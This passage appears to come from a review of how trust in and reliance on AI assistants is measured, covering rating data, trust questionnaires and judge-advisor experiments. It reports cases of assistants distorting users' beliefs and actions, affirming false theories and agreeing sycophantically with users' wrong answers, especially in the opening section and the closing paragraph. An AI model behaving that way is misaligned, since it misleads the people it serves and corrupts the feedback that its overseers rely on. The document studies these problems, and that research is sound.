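Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, an assistant might confirm a man's theory that his neighbours are spying on him, tell a woman that her partner is toxic, or write a break-up message that she sends unchanged. They distinguish the potential for distortion from "actualized" distortion, where the user says something that suggests it has happened.

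Conversations with the potential for severe distortion were rare. Anthropic puts them at roughly 1 in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%, but none for value judgments. They think these figures are likely a lower bound, because people may act on bad advice without realising it was bad, or realise it and never tell the chatbot.

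The December conversations did not come with ratings, so the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Ratings were substantially below average when users showed signs that their value judgments or actions had been distorted. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then said that it didn't sound like them or that they should have trusted their own intuition. But ratings stayed above average when users had taken on false beliefs.

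This looks like the fall in satisfaction that Liang and colleagues found among disappointed buyers, but part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They counted expressions of regret as signs of distorted actions, and people who express regret are likely to click thumbs-down. They counted remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied users, among the signs of distorted beliefs. We can therefore learn little from the data about people who acted on bad advice and did not comment on it.

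Timing may also explain why potentially distorting conversations get better ratings. Positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with potential for distortion became more common over the same period. These conversations would therefore tend to have above-average ratings even if users did not prefer them. This alone could account for a gap of up to about four percentage points.

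The study is also observational, so it can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings, like all thumbs data, come only from people who chose to click. More than 95% of Claude Opus 4.5's classifications were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so calling a severe case "moderate" counts as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, which scores answers by how likely people are to prefer them, would discourage distortion. They wrote 360 prompts that invited distortion, such as an exhausted user asking Claude to decide everything for him, and generated 32 answers to each. Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not change the rate of distortion much, even though Anthropic had trained the model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. The classifier was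 noisy and the prompts were not typical of real use, but the result suggests that developers who want to reduce distortion may have to train against it directly.

### When asking later does not help

A hindsight rating can correct an early one only if the person finds out what happened. Among the Claude users who adopted false beliefs, some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships as a result, and most still held those beliefs. If asked to rate again a month later, they might give an even higher score. In the shopping experiment, the researchers told buyers the truth, but a chatbot company usually has no way of knowing it.

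Learning from what users say next has the same problem, since, like a thumbs-down, it catches only the mistakes that users notice. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a training method that uses the user's next message to judge the model's previous answer in hindsight. If a user complains that she asked for only a yes or a no, the method shows the model her complaint and identifies the words in its original answer that become less likely once the complaint is included.

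Some outcomes arrive too late to be much use in a rating. In Liang and colleagues' model, a rating given after *N* steps can miss at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. If each step is a month and the rating comes after twelve months, it misses at most 25% of that difference when γ is 0.9, but could miss up to 88% when γ is 0.99. A year is long enough to judge a television but not a pension, whose results matter decades later. A simulation can cover a longer period, but Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple one may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

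Other outcomes are ambiguous. Suppose an assistant advises a woman to confront her sister about a debt. She does, and the two stop speaking for a month, then become closer than before. Her rating of the advice depends on when the company asks for it, and she will never know what would have happened if she had kept quiet.

People can also blame a bad result on the wrong thing. A job applicant who sends out a weak cover letter written by an assistant may hear nothing back and blame the job market. A patient may give one star to sound advice about a treatment that works for nine people in ten, because it didn't work for him. With enough patients, a company can average out this kind of bad luck. Averaging won't correct the applicants' ratings if most of them blame the market, because their mistakes all make the rating too high.

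## Questionnaires that ask people whether they trust

Early and hindsight ratings both measure satisfaction, so researchers who want to know about trust usually ask about it directly. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. Questionnaires suit the definition of trust as an attitude, since other people cannot observe an attitude directly.

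A trust questionnaire, or scale, is a list of statements, called items, that a person rates. For example, they might rate "I am confident in the AI" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Their trust score is the average of their ratings.

### How researchers test a scale

Each answer depends on the person's trust, but also on the wording of the item, their mood and how carefully they read. A common way to write this is

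x = τ + λT + e

where *x* is the answer and *T* is the person's trust. The loading λ is how strongly the item responds to trust, the intercept τ is the answer to expect when *T* is zero, and *e* is everything else. An average over several items is more accurate than a single answer because much of *e* cancels out.

Averaging a person's answers across items only makes sense if the items measure the same thing. Researchers check this with confirmatory factor analysis. They state in advance how many underlying quantities, or factors, the items measure and which items belong to each, then test how closely this model reproduces the correlations between people's answers.

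They also check reliability, which usually means how well the items agree with each other. The most common figure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items that vary equally and have an average correlation of *r*, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Seven items with an average correlation of 0.69 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, which indicates excellent reliability. But a scale can be this reliable without measuring trust, since seven questions about how friendly a chatbot seems could also reach 0.94.

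A scale is valid if it measures what it should. Researchers check whether its scores correlate strongly with measures of related attitudes, but not so strongly that the new scale adds nothing. They also check whether scores differ between groups that ought to differ, such as people who have seen a system work and people who have seen it fail.

### The Jian scale

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a trust scale for automated systems that is now the most popular one in research on AI. Researchers usually replace "the system" with "the AI". Seven of its 12 items are positive, such as whether the system is dependable, and five are negative, such as how wary the person is of it.

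Jian and colleagues found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfectly negatively correlated (−0.95 to −0.96). They concluded that their scale measures one thing, with trust at one end and distrust at the other. Many researchers therefore reverse the answers to the negative items and average all 12, while others score trust and distrust separately.

Scharowski and colleagues tested which approach the data support. They showed 1,485 people in the United States one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one system working and the other failing. The working chatbot answered simple questions correctly, for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the failing one answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The working car drove safely through a city, while the failing one did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants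 completed the Jian scale after each video, producing 2,970 sets of answers.

The table compares a one-factor model with one that has separate factors for trust and distrust. RMSEA and SRMR measure the mismatch between model and data, so lower is better. CFI measures the improvement over a model in which the items are unrelated, so higher is better.

| Measure of fit | Researchers' criterion | One factor | Two factors |
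|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The one-factor model failed all three criteria. The two-factor model met two of them, but its RMSEA was well above the limit. The two-factor model therefore fits better, but not very well, and some of the items are probably related in ways that neither model captures.

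Both parts of the scale were reliable, with an alpha of 0.94 for trust and 0.88 for distrust. Scores also differed as they should, with average trust higher for the working chatbot than for the failing one (4.57 versus 2.00) and average distrust lower (2.31 versus 4.81).

However, this was an easy test, because almost anyone would distrust a chatbot that gets the colour of the sky wrong. A developer may need to know whether users respond to a rise in errors from 3% of answers to 6%, and the experiment doesn't show that the scale could detect such a response.

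Scharowski and colleagues recommend averaging the seven positive items into a trust score and the five negative items into a distrust score, without reversing any answers or combining the two scores. They also recommend that researchers check how the scale performs in each new study, or share their data if the sample is too small for this check.

### Why distrust may differ from low trust

A single score can hide large differences between people. Suppose a woman has hardly used a chatbot, has no opinion of it yet, and scores 2 for both trust and distrust. Her brother uses it constantly and has strong opinions both ways, because he relies on it for poems but knows that it invents references. He scores 5 for trust and 6.2 for distrust. If a researcher reverses the negative items and averages all 12 items, both people get 3.67.

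The idea that a person can have high trust and high distrust at once comes from research on relationships between people. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Lewicki, McAllister and Bies, who linked trust to expecting beneficial actions and distrust to expecting harmful ones. Someone who expects neither has low trust without being suspicious, while someone who expects both may work with the other party but monitor the risks.

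The video experiment offers some support for this view. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, much weaker than the one Jian and colleagues found. Part of this correlation comes from the large difference between working and failing systems, which moved the two scores in opposite directions. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

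Trust and distrust were also linked differently to emotion. People who reported more positive feelings had higher trust (a correlation of 0.41), but their distrust was only slightly lower (−0.17). If distrust were the reverse of trust, the two correlations should be about the same size.

But the way people answer questionnaires could also explain these results. Some people misread negative items or pay less attention to them, which can make the items look like a separate factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it has happened with scales for usability and website appearance. The results on emotion have a similar weakness. If some participants choose high numbers whatever the question, every correlation rises, so 0.3 and −0.3 could become 0.4 and −0.2.

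Researchers could test the wording explanation by adding items such as "I am not confident in the AI", which is worded negatively but describes low trust rather than suspicion. If answers to these items grouped with answers about wariness, the second factor would probably be a product of the wording. Visser and colleagues report that few empirical studies have tried to settle the wider debate, and that much of the work on two dimensions repeats common-sense assumptions.

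Reporting separate scores for trust and distrust is still sensible, because readers who think the two are opposites can combine the scores, but nobody can recover them from a published average. Separate scores could also help a developer choose what to fix. Users with low trust and low distrust may only need more experience with the product, while high distrust suggests that something has gone wrong.

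### Other scales and the problem of language models

Researchers can choose from many other scales. The Situational Trust Scale has eight items on trust in an AI system in a particular situation, and a version for self-driving cars has six. Scharowski and colleagues gave participants one of these two versions alongside the Jian scale, and found that situational trust scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the Jian scale's trust score. They also tested the Trust Scale for the AI Context, a newer scale by Hoffman and colleagues, but published those results only in supplementary materials.

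Scores on different trust scales cannot be compared directly, even when both scales run from 1 to 7. For the same video of the working chatbot, average trust was 4.57 on the Jian scale and 5.49 on the Situational Trust Scale. A company that switched scales between two surveys could mistake this difference for a large rise in trust. The difference also means that no score, such as 5, is the right amount of trust for a system that is correct 90% of the time.

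In 2025, Scharowski and colleagues knew of no validated trust questionnaire designed specifically for AI. The chatbot videos are some evidence that the adapted Jian scale works for language models, but participants only watched a staged exchange of simple facts and did not ask for advice, follow it or experience the results.

Better wording alone may not be enough for language models, because one assistant may deserve different levels of trust for different tasks. Scharowski and colleagues argue that separate scores for trust and distrust suit such systems better than a single score. The brother's two scores show that he has mixed views, but not that he trusts the chatbot with poems and distrusts its references. A researcher would have to ask about each task separately to learn that.

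### Does the same score mean the same thing six months later?

To find out whether trust lasts, researchers need to compare a person's scores over time. This requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same level of trust give the same answers whenever they are asked, apart from random variation. In the equation above, each item's loading λ and intercept τ must stay the same, so that only a change in trust *T* can systematically change the answer.

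Invariance can fail because people learn more about a system. In January, a new user may take "dependable" to mean that the chatbot is rarely offline. By July, she knows that chatbots can invent sources, and takes the word to mean that its facts are correct. Suppose this lowers her answers to two of the seven trust items by one point each, although she trusts the chatbot as much as before. Her mean score falls by 2/7, or about 0.29 points, and a researcher could report a loss of trust that never happened. A researcher could also miss a real loss if new interpretations of other items raised her answers to them.

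Researchers test in stages whether the items work the same way on both occasions. They first check that the same items belong to the same factors, then require the loadings to be equal, and finally the intercepts. If the model fits much worse at any stage, at least one item probably works differently from before. Researchers can sometimes identify the items responsible and base the comparison on the rest. Without equal intercepts for at least some items, a difference in average scores is hard to interpret.

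Scharowski and colleagues found no substantial differences in how individual items performed across the four videos, but they reported no invariance test. Each participant also answered questions about two systems in one short session. We can therefore learn little from the validation about whether the Jian scale can track one person's trust in one assistant for half a year.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. In *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies: 18 from East Asia, 11 from Europe, ten from America and six from South Asia. They warn that culture can affect how people express trust as well as how they form it. A higher average score in one country may mean that people there trust AI more, or just that they are more willing to choose high numbers.

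### Short forms for repeated use

People soon tire of answering 12 questions after every task, so researchers who measure trust repeatedly tend to use shorter questionnaires, which give less reliable scores. The Jian trust items' alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation between items of 0.69. With the same average correlation, three items would have an alpha of 0.87, and a single item would have a reliability of only 0.69.

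The loss matters most for tracking individuals. As a rough guide, a change in one person's score is larger than 95% of random changes if it exceeds

1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of scores across people. Across all the videos, the SD of the Jian trust scores was about 1.7. One person's score would therefore have to change by about 1.2 points with seven items, 1.7 points with three, or 2.6 points with one. On a seven-point scale, a single question can reveal that a user has gone from trusting an assistant to distrusting it, but not much less than that.

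A group's average is much steadier than one person's score. With 500 people, a single item is enough to detect a change of about 0.1 points in the average. A company could therefore follow its users as a group by asking them one question a month, as long as the question keeps the same meaning. But researchers cannot check that with factor analysis, which requires answers to several items. A reasonable compromise would be to ask one or two questions often and the full scale every few months.

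### How researchers use questionnaires in practice

Many researchers skip these checks. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews 83 papers from 2005 to January 2021. Only 22 of them defined trust, and they used 11 different definitions. The 32 papers with multi-item questionnaires used 21 different ones.

Only one paper introduced a new questionnaire, though three others combined existing scales and six of the 21 questionnaires had no stated source. Nineteen of the 32 papers changed an existing scale, for example by replacing words or removing items, and Vereschak and colleagues found none that had validated the changes. Another 24 studies used a single question, such as "Rank the agents in order of trust".

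Changing one word in a questionnaire item, such as "the algorithm" to "the decision aid", can change how people react to it. The revised item may then have a different intercept, meaning that people with the same level of trust would rate it higher or lower on average. Researchers could test for this by checking the scale again in their own data. Only 14 of 34 papers reported any statistics of this kind, and these were often just Cronbach's alpha, which cannot show whether a scale measures one factor or two.

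Aquilino and colleagues reviewed more recent work, published before December 2023. They followed the PRISMA guidelines for systematic reviews and selected 45 journal articles from 1,283 search results. Three of the articles measured trustworthiness or perceived trustworthiness instead of trust. Thirteen gave no clear definition of trust, compared with almost three-quarters of the papers in the earlier survey. But Aquilino and colleagues accepted only journal articles that used several items, while 79 of the 83 papers in the earlier survey came from conferences, so some of the apparent improvement may come from how the papers were selected.

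The questionnaires also differed in what they covered. Aquilino and colleagues distinguish cognitive trust, based on judgments of qualities such as competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on an emotional bond. All but two studies included questions about cognitive trust, while only 24 included questions about affective trust, covering qualities such as honesty, benevolence and care. Four studies included affective trust in their definition but not in their questionnaire. A user who feels that a companion chatbot cares about her could score low on a scale about accuracy, even if she would follow its advice without question.

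Researchers also asked people about different things. In 14 of the studies, participants recalled a system they had used, in 13 they carried out a task with one, in nine they read about an imaginary situation, and in the remaining nine they answered about AI in general. A developer can learn little about one assistant from people's views on AI in general, since one respondent may be thinking of a voice assistant and another of a medical scanner.

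### Why people need something to lose

Questionnaires about trust also need something to be at stake. Vereschak and colleagues give the example of a patient whose doctor proposes a treatment. A patient who agrees to a harmless treatment for a mild illness may simply be confident that it will help. Accepting a treatment that could have serious side effects suggests trust.

They found 12 studies in which participants had nothing at stake. Of the 65 quantitative studies for which they report incentives, 48 used virtual consequences, such as lost game points or a simulated car crash, and only 20 used real ones. In 12 of those 20, participants could gain or lose money. Others made people wait a few seconds after each wrong decision, or spend a long time on a puzzle that they could then lose.

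Virtual risks may work if the simulation is convincing, but people know that researchers are not allowed to hurt them. In one simulated emergency evacuation, participants rated the situation's credibility at 1.5 out of 7. Offering participants too much money can put them under pressure and undermine their motivation.

The main validation of the Jian scale has the same weakness, because participants had nothing to lose if the car failed or the chatbot gave a wrong answer. They rated the risk of the failing car at 89 out of 100 and that of the working chatbot at 8, but the car endangered only a pedestrian in a video. By Vereschak and colleagues' standard, their answers may have been closer to judgments of trustworthiness than to trust.

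People can report trust even when they are not in immediate danger. A man sitting at home can say whether he trusts his bank because he knows his savings are in it. People who already rely on an assistant for tax or health questions also have something to lose, so a researcher can ask them about those uses without offering a bonus. It is harder to give participants something to lose in a laboratory, where they use a new system for half an hour and can forget it afterwards.

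### Does stated trust predict what people do?

The main objection to questionnaires is that people who say they trust a system do not always rely on it. In one study in Aquilino and colleagues' review, explanations led clinicians to report more trust in an automated diagnosis but rely on it less, because they were unwilling to follow algorithms that differed from human judgment.

Some researchers avoid the problem by defining trust as behaviour, so that the two cannot differ. Scharowski (2024), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, criticises a study that defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction, a figure that measures reliance rather than trust.

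Scharowski instead distinguishes trust from reliance, so a mismatch between them does not prove that the questionnaire failed. Self-confidence also affects reliance. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which operators did not use an automatic system if they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. If a doctor's trust in a tool rises from 4 to 5 while her self-confidence stays at 6, she may still ignore it, which a researcher who had measured both could explain.

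This reply is right, but someone could use it to defend even a poor scale. If trust scores never predicted behaviour, even when people were free to choose and had something at stake, developers would have little reason to collect them. There is some evidence that they do. Visser and colleagues also cite a 1996 study in which people used the automated systems they trusted and not the ones they distrusted. However, many of the studies in Aquilino and colleagues' review tested whether trust predicted people's intention to use a system. That is weaker evidence, because intention is also measured by questionnaire, and someone in a generous mood may rate both highly.

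Even a strong link between reported trust and behaviour can have another explanation. In one of the reviewed studies, police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. They might have done the same without the AI, so their trust was not necessarily the reason they followed its advice.

Developers therefore need to measure both trust and use, preferably in the same people. If use of the AI tool rose at the insurance clerk's company while trust in it fell, the company could ask whether staff felt forced to use it. If trust was high but use was low, it might look for a practical obstacle, such as a slow login. Neither measure would show whether the letters were good.

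## Comparing what people accept with what was correct

Somebody has to check the insurance clerk's letters to find out whether they were good. Researchers usually avoid this work by asking people questions to which the researchers already know the answers. They can then count how often a person accepts an AI's advice when it is right and how often when it is wrong.

### The judge-advisor design

In the most common set-up, each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then answers again. Psychologists first used this set-up to study how people take advice from each other. Researchers call it a judge-advisor system, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor gives the advice.

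The first answer matters because people can agree with an AI without relying on it. If a doctor has already diagnosed flu when the AI suggests flu, her final diagnosis doesn't show whether the AI influenced her. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) adds an ethical reason for recording the first answer. A doctor whom the AI led to a wrong diagnosis is in an ethically different position from one who would have got it wrong anyway.

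### Eight outcomes and three views

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe three ways to classify them.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
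| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
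| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the first answer and counts every outcome as appropriate unless it is over-reliance or under-reliance. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, object that this view cannot distinguish reliance on the AI from what people would have done without it.

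The appropriateness view comes from Schemmer and colleagues, who count only the four combinations in which a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If the two agree and the person keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If both are wrong and she still ends up with the right answer, the researchers think this has more to do with collaboration than reliance.

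The dominance view comes from *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), which studies how strongly an AI system influences human decisions. The paper calls harmful influence "automation bias" and helpful influence "algorithm appreciation". Some of its labels are confusing. For instance, "beneficial over-reliance" means that a person corrected her mistake on the AI's advice, which most people would call good use of the tool.

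The table fits yes-or-no questions best. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), participants diagnosed each of 60 cases as a cold, influenza or dengue. With three options, a person can say "cold" and the AI "influenza" when the patient has dengue. If she then switches to influenza, she has followed the AI from one wrong answer to another, but the table puts her in the same row as someone who agreed with the AI from the start.

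### Two users with the same accuracy

Suppose two users each decide whether 100 insurance claims are valid, first alone and then with advice from the same AI. For both users, the first answer and the advice are both right in 50 cases and both wrong in eight. Only the AI is right in 30 cases, and only the user is right in 12. The AI alone would therefore score 80%, and either user alone 62%.

When a user and the AI agree, the user's answer doesn't change. They disagree in 42 cases. User A corrects 27 of her 30 mistakes by accepting the AI's advice, but keeps only three of the 12 answers that she got right and the AI got wrong. User B corrects 21 mistakes and keeps nine right answers.

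The two main measures in the appropriateness view are relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). RAIR is the share of wrong first answers that people correct when the advice is right. RSR is the share of right first answers that people keep when the advice is wrong. The table compares them with older measures, including the agreement and switch fractions as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them.

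| Measure | Calculation | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Right final answers ÷ all decisions | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions | 94% | 82% |
| Switch fraction | Answers changed to match the AI's ÷ first disagreements | 86% | 57% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice | 85% | 55% |
| Under-reliance | Right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 4% | 11% |
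| RAIR | Mistakes corrected ÷ first wrong, advice right | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| RSR | Right answers kept ÷ first right, advice wrong | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The users have the same accuracy because, in this example,

right answers = 50 + 30 × RAIR + 12 × RSR

User A accepts 27 pieces of right advice and rejects 3 pieces of wrong advice, while user B accepts 21 and rejects 9, so each makes 30 correct decisions. A company that counted only acceptances would think that user A trusted the AI more, and might be pleased. But user A accepts 90% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong advice, so she barely distinguishes them. User B distinguishes them better, accepting 70% of the right advice and 25% of the wrong advice.

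*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies the judge-advisor design to advice from language models and divides the first of these percentages by the second. A person who accepts wrong advice as often as right advice scores 1. User A scores 1.2 and user B scores 2.8.

The difference would matter if the AI got worse. Suppose an update swapped the disagreement counts, so that only the AI was right in 12 cases and only the user was right in 30. If each user kept accepting right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, user A's accuracy would fall to 68%, while user B's would be 81%.

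Still, neither user did better than the AI alone, and someone who accepted all its advice without reading the claims would also have scored 80%. Both users fail the standard set by Schemmer and colleagues, who say that people show appropriate reliance only if they and the AI do better together than either does alone.

Readers also need to check how a study defines "over-reliance", because different definitions can give different figures for the same behaviour. The 85% for user A includes the eight cases in which she and the AI made the same mistake. Raees and Papangelis instead count right answers that a person changed to wrong ones, as a share of all first disagreements, which gives 9 out of 42, or 21%, for her.

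Cabitza and colleagues use odds ratios. If something happens in *x* of *N* cases, its odds are *x*/(*N* − *x*). Their ratio for automation bias divides the odds that a person abandons a right answer for wrong advice by the odds that she keeps the right answer. User A's ratio is (9/91)/(3/97), or about 3.2, and user B's is about 0.3. A value above 1 means that she abandons right answers for wrong advice more often than she keeps them.

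### Do explanations help people rely on the right advice?

Schemmer and colleagues used RAIR and RSR to test whether explanations improve reliance. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid them 12 cents for each right answer. Half the participants saw only the AI's verdict, while the other half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time, to have enough wrong advice to study.

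| Measure | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Trust questionnaire (1 to 7) | 4.45 | 4.40 |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in RSR was not significant. Trust scores hardly differed. If the change in RAIR was real, a developer who used only the questionnaire would have missed it.

The two measures together suggest that people could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpret the high RSR as a sign that they could. Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in about 30% of the cases where this would correct them and in 28% of those where it would mislead them. Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have had almost the same scores. A high RSR can therefore mean that a person is stubborn, just as a high RAIR can mean that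 she defers to the AI. With explanations, the figures were 39% and 31%, so people may have become slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. In a study of 274 people, Casolin and colleagues tested two styles of explanation, separately and together. One highlights the features that influenced the AI, and the other shows similar examples. Neither style improved any form of reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

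In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. However, people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), so the overall gain is not evidence that they had learned to spot the AI's mistakes.

### What 22 studies measured

For their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results and kept 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance, so researchers know less about people who reject good advice.

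The review also sorts the things researchers tried, or varied, by their effect on appropriate reliance:

- **Helped:** making people think before they accept advice (known as cognitive forcing), explanations that reason deductively, second opinions, and conditions that made it worthwhile to put in effort.
- **Hurt:** harder tasks and a poor first impression of the AI, among others.
- **No effect:** explanations with examples, explanations that highlight features, and showing how uncertain the AI was.

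These results are tentative because most entries under "helped" rest on a single study and the review does not pool effect sizes. The list also leaves out Schemmer and colleagues' finding that highlighted words raised RAIR, although their experiment is one of the 22.

A plausible explanation for the result on effort is that people decide whether checking an AI's answer is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued this in work that included five experiments, described by Casolin and colleagues. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easy to understand, and people used them more when they could earn more for being right. Over-reliance may therefore be a sensible response to an explanation that takes longer to read than the problem takes to solve.

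It is unclear how well these findings apply to people at work. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people, mostly workers from online platforms, and 45% used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About a third simulated the AI. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, surveyed more than 100 earlier papers and found artificial tasks such as recommending medicine for aliens. These tasks give researchers more control because participants have no prior knowledge of them, but Lai and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to real applications.

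### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

A person can lose accuracy by accepting advice too often or too rarely, or by accepting it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions of reliance confuse these problems and can lead to contradictions.

Suppose a third user has the same 100 claims, corrects 28 of her 30 mistakes and keeps none of her 12 right answers. She scores 78%. She would have scored 80% by always following the AI, which suggests she relied on it too little. Yet under the traditional view, 20 of her 22 errors count as over-reliance.

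Guo and colleagues begin with the reliance level, which is how often a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses between the two. The person relies too much if her reliance level is higher than the rational decision-maker's, and too little if it is lower. They then calculate four scores:

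- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always following either the AI or the person, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score.
- *R*ᵐ is the best score the rational decision-maker could get if she had to accept the AI's answer as often as the person did.
- *B* is the person's actual score.

The loss from relying too much or too little, and the loss from accepting advice in the wrong cases, are

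reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

For users A and B, the baseline is 80. If something about each claim reveals who is right, a rational decision-maker accepts the AI's answer in 30 of the 42 disagreements and scores 92. User A accepts it in 36. The highest possible score with 36 acceptances is 86, from accepting all 30 right answers and six wrong ones. Her reliance loss is therefore (92 − 86)/12, or 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (86 − 80)/12, also 0.5.

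User B accepts the AI's answer in only 24 disagreements, but her best possible score is also 86, so she loses as much by relying on the AI too little as user A loses by relying on it too much. User B is better than user A at telling right advice from wrong, but rejecting more of the right advice cancels that advantage.

The benchmark of 92 may be unrealistic. If all the disagreements looked alike, the rational choice would be to follow the AI every time, and nobody could do better than 80. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. One treats each case as if its outcome were knowable, which sets the benchmark too high. The other groups similar cases together, which sets it too low.

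Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to help because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people had relied on it too much, but found that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. A warning to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much, because people needed to know which answers to doubt.

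In another experiment, which used hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their judgments. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show people improving on the AI. A study of appropriate reliance needs a task in which the person and the AI each have information the other lacks.

The framework assumes that a person chooses either her own answer or the AI's. This doesn't suit tasks such as valuing a house, where she can settle on a figure between the two. For such tasks, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far she moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and her first one. If she first says $200,000, the AI says $300,000 and she settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that discrimination loss has more than one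 cause, since a person may misjudge the AI's accuracy or her own.

### Using the measures outside the laboratory

All these measures need a right answer for every case. Researchers can say which hotel reviews are fake because they know that crowd workers wrote the fakes. A company could collect right answers for some tax questions, but not for much of the personal and moral advice people seek, which may have no single right answer, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes.

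RAIR and RSR also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which can change how they behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, while others made their own first. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss, though their discrimination loss was slightly higher. A judge-advisor experiment may therefore overstate how well people decide how much to rely on an AI in ordinary use, where they don't have to answer first.

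People may also stick to an answer once they have given it. Cabitza (2026), in *Under what influence*, reports substantial "self-anchoring bias" in decisions about MRI scans, which undermined the AI's potential benefit. Many users also have no first answer to record. For example, the man with the home office asked a chatbot because he didn't know whether he could deduct it.

Sycophancy is a particular problem for RAIR and RSR. In the usual experiment, the advice doesn't depend on what the participant said. But suppose a chatbot hears a user's opinion on each of the 100 claims and agrees every time, endorsing her 62 right answers and her 38 wrong ones. They never disagree, so both measures are zero divided by zero. Under the traditional view, her 38 wrong answers still count as over-reliance. Agreement can do further harm that none of these counts record, because people may examine an AI's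 reasoning less closely when they like its conclusion.

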